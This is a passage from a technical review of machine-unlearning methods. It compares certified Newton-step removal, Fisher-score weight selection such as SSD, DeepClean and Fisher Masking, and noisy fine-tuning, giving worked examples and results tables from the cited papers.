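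Sekhari and colleagues also proposed deletion capacity, a measure that combines the certificate with accuracy. *Hessian-Free Online Certified Unlearning* (2024) defines it as the largest number of examples that an algorithm can forget with a valid (ε, δ) guarantee while its expected loss on new data stays within a set margin of the best possible.

### Three methods compared on linear models

*Certifiable Machine Unlearning for Linear Models* compares certified removal with two other methods for logistic regression on six datasets. The Fisher variant combines the Newton step and the noise derived for Fisher forgetting:

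w − F⁻¹∇L_r(w) + σF^(−1/4)n,

where σ scales the noise and n is a list of standard normal numbers. The third method, DeltaGrad, approximately replays the original training steps without the deleted examples, then adds equal noise to every weight.

Deleting examples at random hardly changed the fully retrained model's test accuracy until more than 90% of the data was gone. The experimenters therefore concentrated on a harder case, deleting the examples with the largest feature values from a single class. In the largest deletions, this lowered the retrained model's test accuracy by about 10%.

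The paper compares two accuracies a and b using 100|a − b|/(a + b), which gives smaller numbers than the usual difference. For example, accuracies of 60% and 81% differ by 15% on this measure. At σ = 1, the Fisher variant offered the best compromise of the three methods. On the same measure, its test accuracy differed from that of a noise-free retrained model by 0.16% to 1.7%. Its accuracy on the deleted examples differed from that of a retrained model with the same noise by 0.02% to 15%, so on one dataset it was still far from the target.

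More noise generally brought the altered and retrained models closer on the deleted data but made both less accurate. At σ = 100 on handwritten digits, the test-accuracy scores were about 19% for certified removal, 40% for the Fisher variant and 79% for DeltaGrad. If the noise-free retrained model were 88% accurate, these scores would correspond to accuracies of about 60%, 38% and 10%. Certified removal kept its test accuracy until σ reached about 10, but needed a high σ to come close to the retrained model on the deleted data.

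The same σ can produce different amounts of noise in the three methods. Certified removal divides its noise by the number of training examples and adds it to the objective, while the other two add theirs to the weights.

Certified removal was also faster. For the largest deletions at σ = 1, it was 20 and 2.5 times as fast as retraining on the two datasets with at least 2,000 features. The Fisher variant was 0.4 and 1.3 times as fast, so it was slower than retraining on the first.

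### One step or two when there are many weights

The bound of Guo and colleagues shrinks as the dataset grows if the total weight-decay penalty grows with it. If the total penalty stays fixed, κ falls in proportion to 1/n and the bound rises in proportion to n. A fixed penalty is common in the theory of high-dimensional models, where the number of weights d grows with the number of examples.

Zou, Auddy and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings*, analysed this case and concluded that a single Newton step is not enough, even for one deleted example. A few months later, Pandey, Auddy and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions*. Three researchers worked on both papers, and the analysis of the Newton step is much the same. The conclusions differ because the papers use different guarantees,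 which require different noise.

Both papers find that, for a single deletion, the distance r between the altered and retrained weights shrinks roughly as 1/√n after one step and 1/n after two, ignoring logarithmic factors. Zou and colleagues require the probabilities of every possible set of weights to agree within a factor of e^ε, with no allowance δ for exceptions. To achieve this, they use isotropic Laplace noise, whose density falls off as e^(−ε‖b‖/r). In d dimensions, the noise typically has length dr/ε.

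Pandey and colleagues define the guarantee with a hypothesis test in which an attacker sees one set of weights and must decide whether it came from unlearning or from retraining plus noise. Gaussian certifiability requires this to be at least as hard as deciding whether a single number came from a bell curve centred at 0 or one centred at ε, both with standard deviation 1. Adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation r/ε to each weight meets the requirement exactly, and the noise vector's typical length is only √d × r/ε.

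With 10,000 weights, the Laplace noise is about 100 times as long as the Gaussian noise. In this setting, the noise changes a prediction by roughly its length divided by √n. The table shows what happens when d grows in proportion to n with ε fixed.

| Guarantee | Typical noise length | Prediction error after one step | Prediction error after two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every outcome within a factor of e^ε | dr/ε | Does not shrink | Shrinks as 1/√n |
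| Gaussian certifiability | √d × r/ε | Shrinks as 1/√n | Shrinks as 1/n |

At ε = 1, the two guarantees look similar on average. An attacker who starts with even odds can be right at most 73% of the time under the stricter guarantee and 69% under the Gaussian one. The guarantees differ more in rare cases. About one in 740 draws from the bell curve centred at 1 is above 4, where that curve is at least 33 times as high as the other, whereas the stricter guarantee never allows a ratio above 2.7.

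Ruling out such cases requires a lot of noise. The probability ratio under Laplace noise reaches its limit only when the noise points almost exactly along the error it has to hide, which hardly ever happens in thousands of dimensions. For a typical draw, the logarithm of the ratio is around ε/√d, so the noise is far stronger than it usually needs to be. The stricter definition therefore gives more protection at the same ε, and this accounts for part of the lost accuracy.

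The same reasoning suggests that ordinary (ε, δ)-unlearning also needs only one step, because it allows rare exceptions and can therefore use Gaussian noise. At δ = 0.00001, the standard formula gives 4.8 times the noise that Gaussian certifiability requires, regardless of the number of weights.

Pandey and colleagues tested the two kinds of noise after one Newton step, using logistic regression with equal numbers of weights and examples. As both rose from 500 to 5,000, the error with Laplace noise stayed about the same, while the error with Gaussian noise fell to around a third. These results agree with both papers' theory.

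Neither result covers large deletions. The one-step proof requires the number of deleted examples to grow more slowly than the fourth root of n, about 32 for a million examples. Zou and colleagues' version, with extra steps, allows growth up to the cube root, or 100. Both definitions also let the guarantee fail for a small fraction of datasets, so an owner with very unusual data may have no guarantee. Both proofs assume a convex loss with a strongly convex penalty.

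### What breaks in a deep network

Guo and colleagues state that their method does not support non-convex losses. In a deep network, negative curvature can make a Newton step increase the loss. For example, if the gradient is 1 and the curvature is −2, the step is +0.5, which is uphill. If the curvature is zero, H has no inverse, as in the null-space example. Very small curvature can make the step too large. A gradient of 0.01 and a curvature of 0.0001 give a step of size 100.

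The error bound also requires constants that limit how fast the gradient and curvature can change over all values the weights might take. A line of algebra gives these constants for logistic regression, but nobody knows useful values for a large network. A guess that is too low makes the reported ε too low.

Mehta and colleagues mainly address the size of the Hessian. They assume that only some of a network's weights carry information about a given example, and update just those. To find them, they add small random disturbances to the example, run each version through the network, and record the loss and the activity in every part of each layer. A statistical test then selects parts until the rest provide no further information about the loss. They apply the Newton step and noise of Sekhari and colleagues only to the chosen weights, so the owner inverts a much smaller matrix.

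This made the step feasible for a network of about 24 million weights that recognises the same person in different camera images. Each deletion took around three minutes. At ε = 0.0005, the network could support fewer than ten deletions. At ε = 0.1, it could forget all the images of a person without a noticeable loss of accuracy on the others. For a larger face-recognition network, the memory limit left room for only one part of one layer.

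Those values of ε are hard to trust. The theory requires trained weights at which the loss does not curve downwards in any direction, and Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary training does not generally find such points. They add to the diagonal of the Hessian to make the step usable, but that does not make the loss convex. The step also changes only the weights the test selects, so any trace of the deleted example in the other weights remains.

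### A certificate without convexity

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks*, drop the convexity assumption. They add a damping term μ to the Hessian, which gives the step

w − (H + μI)⁻¹∇L_r(w).

If the damping μ is large enough, every direction has positive curvature and the inverse exists. *On Newton's Method to Unlearn Neural Networks* (2024) instead sets the damping automatically by penalizing the cube of the step's length, so longer steps are damped more.

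Zhang and colleagues also keep the length of the weight vector below a limit C throughout training. They then prove that the distance between the altered and retrained weights is at most

2C(MC + μ)/(μ + h),

where h is the lowest curvature at the trained weights and M limits how fast the curvature can change. Gaussian noise in proportion to this bound gives the (ε, δ) guarantee. The proof still assumes that training finds the best weights within the limit, although a second version allows for training that stops early with a small gradient.

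The bound doesn't help if the loss curves downwards in any direction, because h is then negative and the bound is always larger than 2C. Any two weight vectors of length at most C are at most 2C apart even without a Newton step. An owner could therefore skip the step, add noise for a distance of 2C, and get the same certificate with less noise. This is the simple baseline of Koloskova and colleagues, which adds so much noise that the network is useless at ε = 1.

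Measurements on an All-CNN trained on CIFAR-10 point the same way:

| Damping μ | Bound on the distance | Actual distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35,077.8 | 26.51 |
| 10 | 390.3 | 26.18 |
| 100 | 78.5 | 26.17 |
| 1,000 | 47.0 | 26.17 |
| 10,000 | 43.8 | 26.17 |

Damping reduced the bound by a factor of 800 but barely changed the actual distance. At μ = 10,000 the step is presumably close to zero, so 26.17 is roughly the distance between the original and retrained weights. Less damping allows longer steps, but these did not bring the weights any closer to the retrained ones.

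Even the smallest bound, a distance of 43.8, requires a lot of noise, with a standard deviation of about 98 on every weight at ε = 1 and δ = 0.1. Zhang and colleagues used much looser settings, including ε = 1,000, when they measured how the guarantee affects accuracy. At that value, the two probabilities may differ by a factor of e^1000, which places no practical limit on an attacker. They also set the smoothness constants by hand, and acknowledge that this makes the certified level imprecise.

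To avoid inverting the Hessian, the method estimates the step from a sample of examples, which was 470 times as fast as an exact calculation on a small network. The estimate adds an error term to the bound, and after a correction to the paper, this term no longer vanishes as damping increases. For a million weights and a 10% chance of failure, it is at least 128C times the limit on curvature.

The accuracy tests used what Zhang and colleagues call a relatively loose guarantee. These are the results for the same network and dataset:

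| Network | Forget-set accuracy (%) | Retain-set accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.0 | 90.7 | 83.0 |
| Retrained | 82.7 | 90.1 | 82.4 |
| Newton step with Fisher information | 88.0 | 90.7 | 83.0 |
| Mehta and colleagues' method | 88.2 | 91.0 | 83.3 |
| Certified step of Zhang and colleagues | 87.8 | 90.7 | 83.0 |

None of the three methods lost noticeable accuracy, but none came close to the retrained model on the forget set. The certified network took longer than the retrained one to relearn the deleted images, 25 passes against 17, and a membership attack did slightly worse on it, with 78.0% accuracy against 79.8%. Zhang and colleagues take these results as evidence of forgetting. But the certified network's accuracy on the deleted images was almost the same as the original network's, so the noise may simply have made it slower to train.

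## Using Fisher scores to choose which weights to change

Fisher forgetting adds noise to every weight. Several methods published in 2023 instead change only the weights that matter mainly for the forget set. They compute each weight's diagonal Fisher value twice, once on the forget set and once on the retain set or the full training data. If a weight has a high value on the forget set and a low one elsewhere, changing it should affect the deleted examples much more than the others.

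### Shrinking specialised weights

*Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening* (Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup, 2023) introduced Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), which relies on the tendency of large networks to memorise some training examples. SSD is meant to remove specific knowledge, such as what Jane Smith looks like, but keep general knowledge, such as the shape of a person. Zeroing every weight that affects the forget set would destroy both, because most weights have some effect on it.

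Let F_f,i and F_D,i be the Fisher values of weight i on the forget set and on the full training data, each averaged over the examples. SSD selects the weight if

F_f,i > α F_D,i

and then multiplies it by

β_i = min(μ F_D,i / F_f,i, 1).

The threshold α sets how specialised a weight must be to be selected, and μ sets how much of a selected weight remains. The paper writes μ as λ, but this λ is unrelated to the damping that other methods add to the Hessian. The table applies the rule to four invented weights, with α = 10, μ = 1 and a forget set that makes up 1% of the data.

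| Weight | Value before | F on all data | F on forget set | Ratio | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 2 | −0.50 | 0.010 | 0.080 | 8 | −0.50 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.004 | 0.060 | 15 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 1.20 | 0.001 | 0.050 | 50 | 0.024 |

Foster and colleagues shrank weights instead of zeroing them so that weights just above the threshold would lose less than highly specialised ones. With their settings, the difference is small, because a selected weight always keeps less than μ/α of its value. That limit is 0.2% with the settings they used for faces (α = 50, μ = 0.1) and 10% in this example, where a weight with a ratio of 10.1 loses 90% of its value but one with a ratio of 9.9 doesn't change.

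SSD computes F_D on the full data rather than the retain set so that the owner can compute it once, store it and discard the training data. Foster and colleagues argue that the two sets give nearly identical values when the forget set is small. The approximation is less accurate for the weights most specialised to the forget set. If the forget set is a fraction p of the data, F_D,i already includes p × F_f,i, so the ratio F_f,i / F_D,i can never exceed 1/p. When the forget set is 10% of the data, α = 10 therefore selects no weights. At 5%, it selects only weights that are more than 19 times as sensitive on the forget set as on the retain set.

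### Resetting or masking them

*DeepClean* (Shi, Ghalyan and colleagues, 2023) divides each weight's forget-set value by its retain-set value and resets the weight to zero if the ratio exceeds a threshold γ. It then freezes the other weights and fine-tunes the reset ones on the retain set. The four weights in the table have ratios of 1, 8.6, 17.5 and 99. DeepClean usually uses a threshold of 2 to delete a class, so it would reset the last three.

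*Unlearning with Fisher Masking* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) ranks weights by the difference F_f,i − F_r,i, where F_r,i is the retain-set value. The method sets the top 2% of weights to zero, or 4% for handwritten digits, and then fine-tunes the network. In the example, the differences are 0, 0.071, 0.057 and 0.049, so it would first zero weight 2, which SSD does not change. Ranking by difference favours weights with a large effect on the forget set, while ranking by ratio favours weights specialised for the forget set, even if their effect is small.

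Liu and colleagues support their method with a proof for linear regression that treats F as diagonal. It limits the KL divergence between the retrained and masked models by a constant plus a term proportional to

Σ (F_f,i / (F_i F_r,i))²,

summed over the weights that the mask leaves in place. This sum shrinks with every weight masked and is zero when the mask covers the whole model, so it cannot tell an owner when to stop. It also contains the ratio of the two Fisher values, although the method ranks weights by their difference. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no similar bound for deep networks.

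### How close the results came to retraining

The first table shows the 2023 results for SSD on ResNet-18. Each cell lists results for the original, retrained and altered networks, in that order, except that the time column omits the original. The membership column shows the share of deleted images that an attack labelled as training data. CIFAR-20 groups the classes of CIFAR-100 into 20 broader ones.

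| Request | Retain accuracy (%) | Forget-set accuracy (%) | Membership (%) | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One class, CIFAR-20 | 82.7 / 82.1 / 83.0 | 80.4 / 0 / 0 | 82.6 / 13.5 / 6.7 | 441 / 122 |
| Rockets, CIFAR-100 | 76.3 / 72.8 / 74.5 | 80.9 / 0 / 0 | 93.4 / 1.0 / 2.2 | 1,805 / 120 |
| Rockets within a wider class, CIFAR-20 | 82.5 / 81.5 / 82.4 | 79.3 / 10.7 / 2.2 | 89.4 / 3.9 / 10.8 | 453 / 121 |
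| 100 random images, CIFAR-10 | 90.7 / 91.5 / 88.7 | 95.3 / 94.1 / 93.6 | 75.8 / 74.2 / 72.7 | 308 / 121 |

SSD worked well for forgetting whole classes. It made the CIFAR-100 network forget the rocket class by changing 1.7% of the weights, and the altered network was slightly more accurate on the retained classes than the retrained one. SSD took longer on a vision transformer with 85 million weights, about 656 seconds, and the transformer then scored 88.9% on the retained classes, compared with 90.1% after retraining.

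The test with 100 random images provides little evidence of forgetting, because the original network would have passed it too. The original network's forget-set accuracy was only 1.2 points above the retrained network's, while SSD's had a standard deviation of five points across runs. The attack also labelled 74% of the images as training data when applied to the retrained network, which had not been trained on them.

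In the same four tests, Fisher forgetting left retain accuracy between 1% and 13% and took 27 to 240 times as long as SSD. In the 2020 experiments, it lowered test accuracy by only two to six points. The noise was probably far too strong for the networks in the four tests, which would make the comparison unfair to Fisher forgetting.

Shi and colleagues tested DeepClean by deleting a random 10% of the training images. This table compares the retrained network, ordinary fine-tuning on the retain set, and DeepClean, in that order.

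| Data and network | Retain accuracy (%) | Forget-set accuracy (%) | Membership (%) | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.5 / 99.9 / 98.7 | 94.6 / 95.3 / 90.9 | 74.7 / 75.0 / 69.4 | 284 / 71 / 71 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 92.8 / 98.5 / 95.6 | 92.6 / 92.8 / 88.7 | 73.3 / 77.3 / 70.5 | 201 / 54 / 60 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 100 / 100 / 99.9 | 61.0 / 99.9 / 87.9 | 13.8 / 91.3 / 54.4 | 2,806 / 71 / 69 |
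| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 100 / 100 / 88.7 | 62.5 / 99.7 / 66.4 | 30.9 / 91.3 / 54.0 | 1,832 / 52 / 60 |

On CIFAR-10, ordinary fine-tuning came closer than DeepClean to the retrained model's forget-set accuracy. Shi and colleagues argue that the retrained model's score was too high and a lower score, nearer to test accuracy, would be better. But the retrained model is the standard, whatever its score. DeepClean's advantage is clearer on CIFAR-100, where the original networks had memorised much more. Even there, the attack labelled 54% of the deleted images as training data after DeepClean, well above the figures for retraining.

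In every test of forgetting a whole class, DeepClean reduced accuracy on the forget set to zero. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy on the retain set was 98.3% with ResNet-18 and 90.9% with VGG-16, compared with 96.0% and 91.8% after retraining.

Fine-tuning is essential to DeepClean. In three of four VGG-16 tests, resetting the weights without fine-tuning left retain accuracy between 1% and 17%. Liu and colleagues reset far fewer weights and did much less damage. They deleted one class at a time from four networks on four datasets, with three seeds each, and measured accuracy on test images. Each pair of numbers below gives accuracy on the other classes, then on the deleted class.

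| Method | Before fine-tuning (%) | After fine-tuning (%) | Passes through the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | – | 76.1 / 0.0 | 91.7 |
| Fine-tuning only | 74.2 / 84.7 | 74.8 / 54.1 | 3.3 |
| Random masking | 68.5 / 84.1 | 75.8 / 27.2 | 3.5 |
| Fisher forgetting | 37.9 / 0.2 | 75.9 / 0.0 | 3.4 |
| Fisher Masking | 67.4 / 1.4 | 76.3 / 0.0 | 2.1 |

Fisher Masking was much better than Fisher forgetting before fine-tuning, but afterwards they were almost equal. Random masking followed by fine-tuning left half as much accuracy on the deleted class as fine-tuning alone. So some of the benefit comes from disturbing the network before fine-tuning, whichever weights the mask covers.

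### When both sets depend on the same weights

These selection rules assume that information about the forget set is stored in individual weights that matter little for the retain set. This assumption can fail completely even in a model with two weights. Suppose both weights start at zero, the retained example has gradient (1, 1) and label 1, and the deleted example has gradient (1, 0) and label 2. Training on both examples gives the weights (2, −1), while training on the retained example alone gives (0.5, 0.5), so the deleted example moved each weight by 1.5.

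In this least-squares model, the Fisher values are the squared gradients, (1, 1) on the retain set and (1, 0) on the forget set. The forget-to-retain ratios are 1 and 0, so neither weight looks specialised to the forget set. SSD and DeepClean would change nothing, and the model would still predict 2 for the deleted example, whereas the retrained model predicts 0.5.

Something similar may have happened with photographs of the sea, which share a CIFAR-20 label with four other kinds of outdoor scene. A ResNet-18 retrained without them still classified 91.5% of them correctly, because it could use what it had learned from the other scenes. SSD removed too much, reducing accuracy on the sea photographs to 75.4%, and the attack labelled only 21.8% of them as training data, compared with 52.1% for the retrained network. On the vision transformer, the attack labelled 82.2% as training data after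 SSD and 66.0% after retraining, which suggests that SSD removed too little.

Random deletions are harder still for a ratio rule. If the owner deletes 5,000 of 50,000 images at random, the network has trained on the deleted and remaining images in the same way, so each weight should have about the same Fisher value on both. The ratios differ from 1 by chance or because of a few unusual images. Shi and colleagues found that about half the weights had a ratio above 1, as chance would produce. For random deletions they mostly used γ = 1.1, so DeepClean may have reset a nearly random selection of weights.

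Perfectly memorised examples may also have little influence on which weights are chosen, because DeepClean and Fisher Masking use the empirical Fisher, which shrinks as the fit improves. An example whose correct class has a probability of 0.999 contributes about 10,000 times less to the forget-set score than one at 0.9.

Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, tested whether the choice of weights matters. They trained ResNet-18 networks to mislabel one deleted class while allowing only half the weights to change. They chose the half with the largest gradients on the class, the half with the largest diagonal Fisher values, or a random half. In a fourth version, every weight could change. All four versions reached 0% accuracy on the deleted class.

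The class was still easy to identify from the networks' internal features. Habbati and colleagues averaged these features over five images of the class, then checked whether other images of it were closer to this average than to the averages for the retained classes. On CIFAR-10, this attack recognised 93.4% of the images after training with the Fisher mask, 93.9% with the random mask and 93.6% with no mask, compared with 41.5% for the retrained network. On CIFAR-100, the attack did no better on the masked networks than on the retrained one, so it could not show what they had retained.

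The gradient masks also depended little on the class. Masks for two different CIFAR-10 classes had an overlap of 0.40, compared with 0.33 for random masks of the same size. Habbati and colleagues say the results were equal because the forget-set gradients are concentrated in the later layers. This explanation seems weak because the final block and output layer, which contained about 83% of the squared gradient on CIFAR-10, also contain 75% of the weights.

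These experiments do not rule out a benefit from SSD's or DeepClean's ratio, because the Fisher mask did not compare the forget set with the retain set. *Improving Unlearning with Model Updates Probably Aligned with Gradients* (2025) also found that the choice of mask can matter. Most of its new masks gave better membership and forget-set results than an existing gradient mask, but moderately reduced accuracy. However, those tests mainly measured outputs, and Habbati and colleagues found the remaining information in internal features.

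Later methods deal with shared weights in different ways. *Exploring Nonlinear Pathway in Parameter Space for Machine Unlearning* (2025) first excludes the weights that matter most to the retain set, then chooses from the rest by their effect on the forgetting loss. *Understanding Fine-tuning in Approximate Unlearning* (2024) builds its mask from the retain set instead of the forget set. Vurity, Yan and Albanese (2026) compare the signal-to-noise ratios of gradients from sensitive and non-sensitive data, and put weights that depend on others in the same layer in a separate category.

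### Forgetting without the retain set

A model's owner may no longer have the retain set when a deletion request arrives. SSD can still work if the owner stored F_D beforehand, but DeepClean and Fisher Masking cannot, because they need the retain set both to compute the scores and to fine-tune the model.

Fisher-guided noise injection needs only the trained model and the forget set. It computes the diagonal Fisher values on the forget set and selects the most influential weights in each layer, with a cutoff that adapts to the layer. A single cutoff for the whole network could take too many weights from layers with large gradients and miss others entirely. The method then adds noise n to the selected weights and adjusts it by training to maximise

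L_f(w + m ⊙ n),

where L_f is the loss on the forget set, m is 1 for selected weights and 0 for the rest, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. Anjarlekar and Pombra (2025), in *LLM Unlearning using Gradient Ratio-Based Influence Estimation and Noise Injection*, also add noise to selected weights, but in language models and before further fine-tuning.

The noise in Fisher forgetting is random with a known covariance, which makes its KL bound possible. In this method, training instead pushes the noise in directions that raise the forget-set loss. That suits deleting a whole class, but when the forget set is made up of random images, it could produce the Streisand effect unless training stops at the right point.

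Without the retain set, the method also cannot distinguish weights that matter mainly for the forget set from weights that the whole network needs. In the table of four weights, weight 1 has the highest forget-set value but is just as important for all the other data. Ranking by forget-set value alone would add noise to that weight first. The layer-by-layer cutoff changes how many weights are selected from each layer, but it does not compare a weight's importance for the forget set with its importance for the retain set.

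*Representation Unlearning* (2026) measured the effect of missing retain data in a different kind of method, which uses the weights of the output layer as stand-ins for typical examples of each class. As the stand-ins were made less accurate, retain accuracy fell but accuracy on a deleted class stayed near zero. So forgetting can look successful even when the method has damaged accuracy on the data it should preserve.

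*An Information Theoretic Approach to Machine Unlearning* (2024), a follow-up from the developers of SSD, presents a method that doesn't choose which weights to change. The method is based on the view that a model is more likely to memorise an example when it gains a lot of information from it. It makes the model's outputs less sensitive to small changes in the forget-set inputs. It was competitive with other methods that don't use a retain set.

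Papers name these settings inconsistently. Many use "zero-shot unlearning" when the forget set is available but the retain set is not. According to *Jellyfish* (2026), the first zero-shot methods had access to neither set. *Memory-Coupled Unlearning for Data-Absent Identity Forgetting* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses "data-absent" for a method that has the retain set but lacks the full forget set.

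### Thresholds and the missing guarantee

The thresholds strongly affect the outcome. Foster and colleagues used values of α from 5 to 50 and of μ from 0.1 to 1, depending on the network and the request. They found suitable values with a 50-run search on two classes that also appear in their results. They call having to choose these values a practical limitation, but note that each varied by no more than a factor of 10 across two very different networks.

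DeepClean has the same difficulty. In *DeepClean*, a set of slides about the method, Gourgoulias (2024) notes that raising the threshold reduces the number of weights to update but may leave information about the forget set in the model. Shi and colleagues chose γ by judgement, and their usual value for random deletions did not work for VGG-16 on CIFAR-100.

Both groups propose choosing the settings automatically. Foster and colleagues suggest estimating them from the distribution of losses on the forget set. They later developed an adaptive version of SSD, described as free of parameter tuning in the title cited by *Deep Unlearning* (2023). Shi and colleagues suggest choosing γ by constrained optimisation. They also propose recalculating the Fisher values during fine-tuning, since the right weights to change may shift as the network changes. An automatic rule would spare the owner a search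 for settings, but it would still need a way to tell whether forgetting has succeeded without using a retrained model.

Even with ideal thresholds, none of these methods limits how much information about the forgotten data remains. The Fisher values measure how sensitive the outputs are to each weight, but not how far the weight is from the value it would have after retraining without that data. Shrinking a weight towards zero does not necessarily bring it closer to that value. Without a limit on the distance, the owner cannot calculate how much noise would hide it, and SSD, DeepClean and Fisher Masking add no such noise. In the CIFAR-100 rocket test, SSD left 98.3% of the weights unchanged, so any trace of the rockets in those weights remained available to an attacker with white-box access.

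Foster and colleagues acknowledge that SSD has no mathematical guarantee. They also warn that SSD can process only a finite number of requests before accuracy on the retain set begins to fall, because it has no step to repair the damage.

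## Noisy fine-tuning with a guarantee, and its loss of accuracy

Methods that select weights by their Fisher scores offer no guarantee of forgetting, and the certified Newton steps need constants that nobody can calculate for a deep network. Koloskova and colleagues certify a network without those constants. They scale down the trained weight vector, then fine-tune it on the retain set, limiting the length of every gradient and adding Gaussian noise at every step. *SoK* (2026), a survey, describes noisy fine-tuning as the typical route to a guarantee when the loss is not convex. However, the amount of noise can erase most of what the network has learned.

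### How repeated noise hides the starting point

The procedure first clips the weights. If the weight vector is longer than a radius C0, it shrinks to length C0 without changing direction. Each step is then

w ← w − γ(clip(g) + κw) + n.

Here g is the gradient on a batch of retained examples, and clip(g) shortens it to length C1 if it is longer. The step size is γ, κ is an optional weight decay, and n is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, added to every weight. After T steps, the owner fine-tunes on the retain set without clipping or noise to recover accuracy. This phase doesn't use the forget set, so it cannot weaken the guarantee.

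The proof compares a run that starts from the original network with one that starts from the retrained network. Both take the same kind of noisy steps on the retain set. Clipping keeps the two starting points at most 2C0 apart. The guarantee requires that someone who sees only the final weights can hardly tell which run produced them.

Suppose there is just one weight, the runs start at −1 and 1, and each step only adds noise with σ = 2. As in Fisher forgetting, the KL divergence is the squared gap divided by twice the noise variance, so hiding the whole gap of 2 in one step leaves a divergence of 0.5 nats. With 100 steps, each step has to hide only a hundredth of the gap and contributes 0.00005 nats, for a total of 0.005 nats, 100 times less than with one step. The intermediate weights must stay secret, however, because the divergence is still 0.5 nats for an observer who sees the result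 of the first step.

This effect, privacy amplification by iteration, comes from *Privacy Amplification by Iteration* (2018), which studied private training. *From Noisy Fixed-Point Iterations to Private ADMM for Centralized and Federated Learning* (2023) gives an informal rule. If revealing the result of a step causes a privacy loss of ε, revealing only the result k steps later causes a loss of about ε/k.

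Gradient steps can push the two runs apart. The 2018 analysis requires every step to be a contraction, which never increases the distance between two weight vectors. This holds for small enough gradient steps on a smooth, convex loss, as in the analysis of Hardt and colleagues, but not for a deep network. Gradient clipping removes the need for this condition by limiting each gradient's length to C1. Two clipped gradients differ by at most 2C1, so for any loss, one step can widen the gap by at most 2γC1.

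The noise must therefore hide the initial gap plus everything the gradients might add, a total of 2C0 + 2C1γT. Split equally over T steps, this costs

2(C0 + C1γT)²/(Tσ²) nats.

The proof uses the Rényi divergence, a relative of KL that gives more weight to rare but revealing outcomes. Converting the result into (ε, δ)-unlearning gives the noise needed without weight decay:

σ² = 9 log(1/δ)(C0 + C1γT)²/(ε²T).

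The owner chooses every quantity in this formula. It contains no curvature or smoothness constant, and it doesn't depend on how the original network was trained.

*Langevin Unlearning* (Chien, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adds noise during both the original training and the unlearning. The noisy training brings the weights to a stable distribution determined by the dataset. When a deletion request arrives, the model's owner continues the same noisy descent on the retain set, and the divergence from the distribution that set determines shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. The proof covers non-convex losses if they are smooth, but its bound on the speed of convergence is extremely pessimistic. If the weight vector has a maximum length of 1 and each step's noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the bound contains a factor of at least e^400.

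Chien and colleagues acknowledge that their non-convex bound is too loose for practical use, and they tested only logistic regression. In those tests, one noisy step was enough to remove one example with about the same accuracy as retraining, which took 10,000 steps. Removing 100 examples at once took up to about 2,500 steps at ε = 1.

### The noise a large network would need

Take a network with 4.36 million weights, the size of a digit classifier that appears in a later test. Let C0 = 1, ε = 1, δ = 0.00001 and T = 100, and set γ = C0/(C1T), for which 100 is the number of steps that needs the least noise per step. The formula gives

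σ² = 9 × 11.5 × (1 + 1)²/100 ≈ 4.1,

so σ is about 2. The noise in one step has a typical length of σ times the square root of the number of weights, or about 4,250. The clipped network has a length of at most 1, and one gradient step moves it by at most 0.01.

Taking more steps reduces the noise in each step but not the total. With 10,000 steps and a step size one hundredth as large, σ falls to 0.2. In both cases, the accumulated noise on each weight has a standard deviation of about 20, more than twice the 9.7 needed when all the noise is added at once. The gradient steps can repair little of the damage, because together they can move the weight vector by at most 1. Koloskova and colleagues compare methods by the most noise added in any one step, which favours methods that spread the noise over many steps.

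Weight decay changes this calculation. Each step shrinks both the gap between the runs and the noise from earlier steps by a factor of 1 − γκ. For γκ between ½ and 1, the required noise is

σ² = 72γκ log(1/δ)(C0(1 − γκ)^T + C1/κ)²/ε².

The influence of C0 now decays exponentially, so the owner can start with a larger clipping radius. But the trained weights shrink at the same rate. Some of the paper's CIFAR-10 runs used γκ = ½ and 11 noisy steps, which shrank the trained weights to 1/2,048 of their clipped length.

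A second version clips the whole weight vector to a radius C2 at every step before adding noise. Each step then multiplies δ by a fixed factor below 1, so the number of steps needed grows only with log(1/δ). This version needs fewer steps than gradient clipping but may need more noise per step when the step size is small.

Small changes to the weights can greatly reduce accuracy. Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026), in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, flipped the signs of random first-layer weights in five pre-trained image classifiers. This changed each weight vector by at most 2% of its length but lowered accuracy by 12% to 82%. The length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of weights, while the clipping radius stays fixed. Koloskova and colleagues acknowledge this "curse of dimensionality" as a limit on their method.

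### Experiments on small networks

The main experiments used networks with about 4,000 weights for handwritten digits and 20,000 for CIFAR-10. The forget set was a random 10% of the data, and the target was ε = 1 with δ = 0.00001. This table shows how many passes through the data each method needed to reach a given accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Target accuracy (%) | Retraining | All noise at once, then fine-tuning | Noisy steps with clipped gradients | Noisy steps with clipped weights |
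|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 35 | 11 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| 40 | 18 | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| 45 | 23 | 17 | 16 | 17 |
| 50 | 30 | 25 | 23 | 24 |

Noisy fine-tuning saved between 20% and 50% of the passes. A simple baseline that adds all its noise at once achieved most of the same benefit over retraining. The relative saving was smallest at 50% accuracy. That is still low for CIFAR-10, on which the larger All-CNN that Zhang and colleagues tested scored over 80%.

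The noisy phase lasted fewer than 100 steps. In the plotted run, it reduced accuracy to almost zero, but ordinary fine-tuning then overtook retraining within about one pass over the data. Such a drop matters little when the network is small enough to train again quickly.

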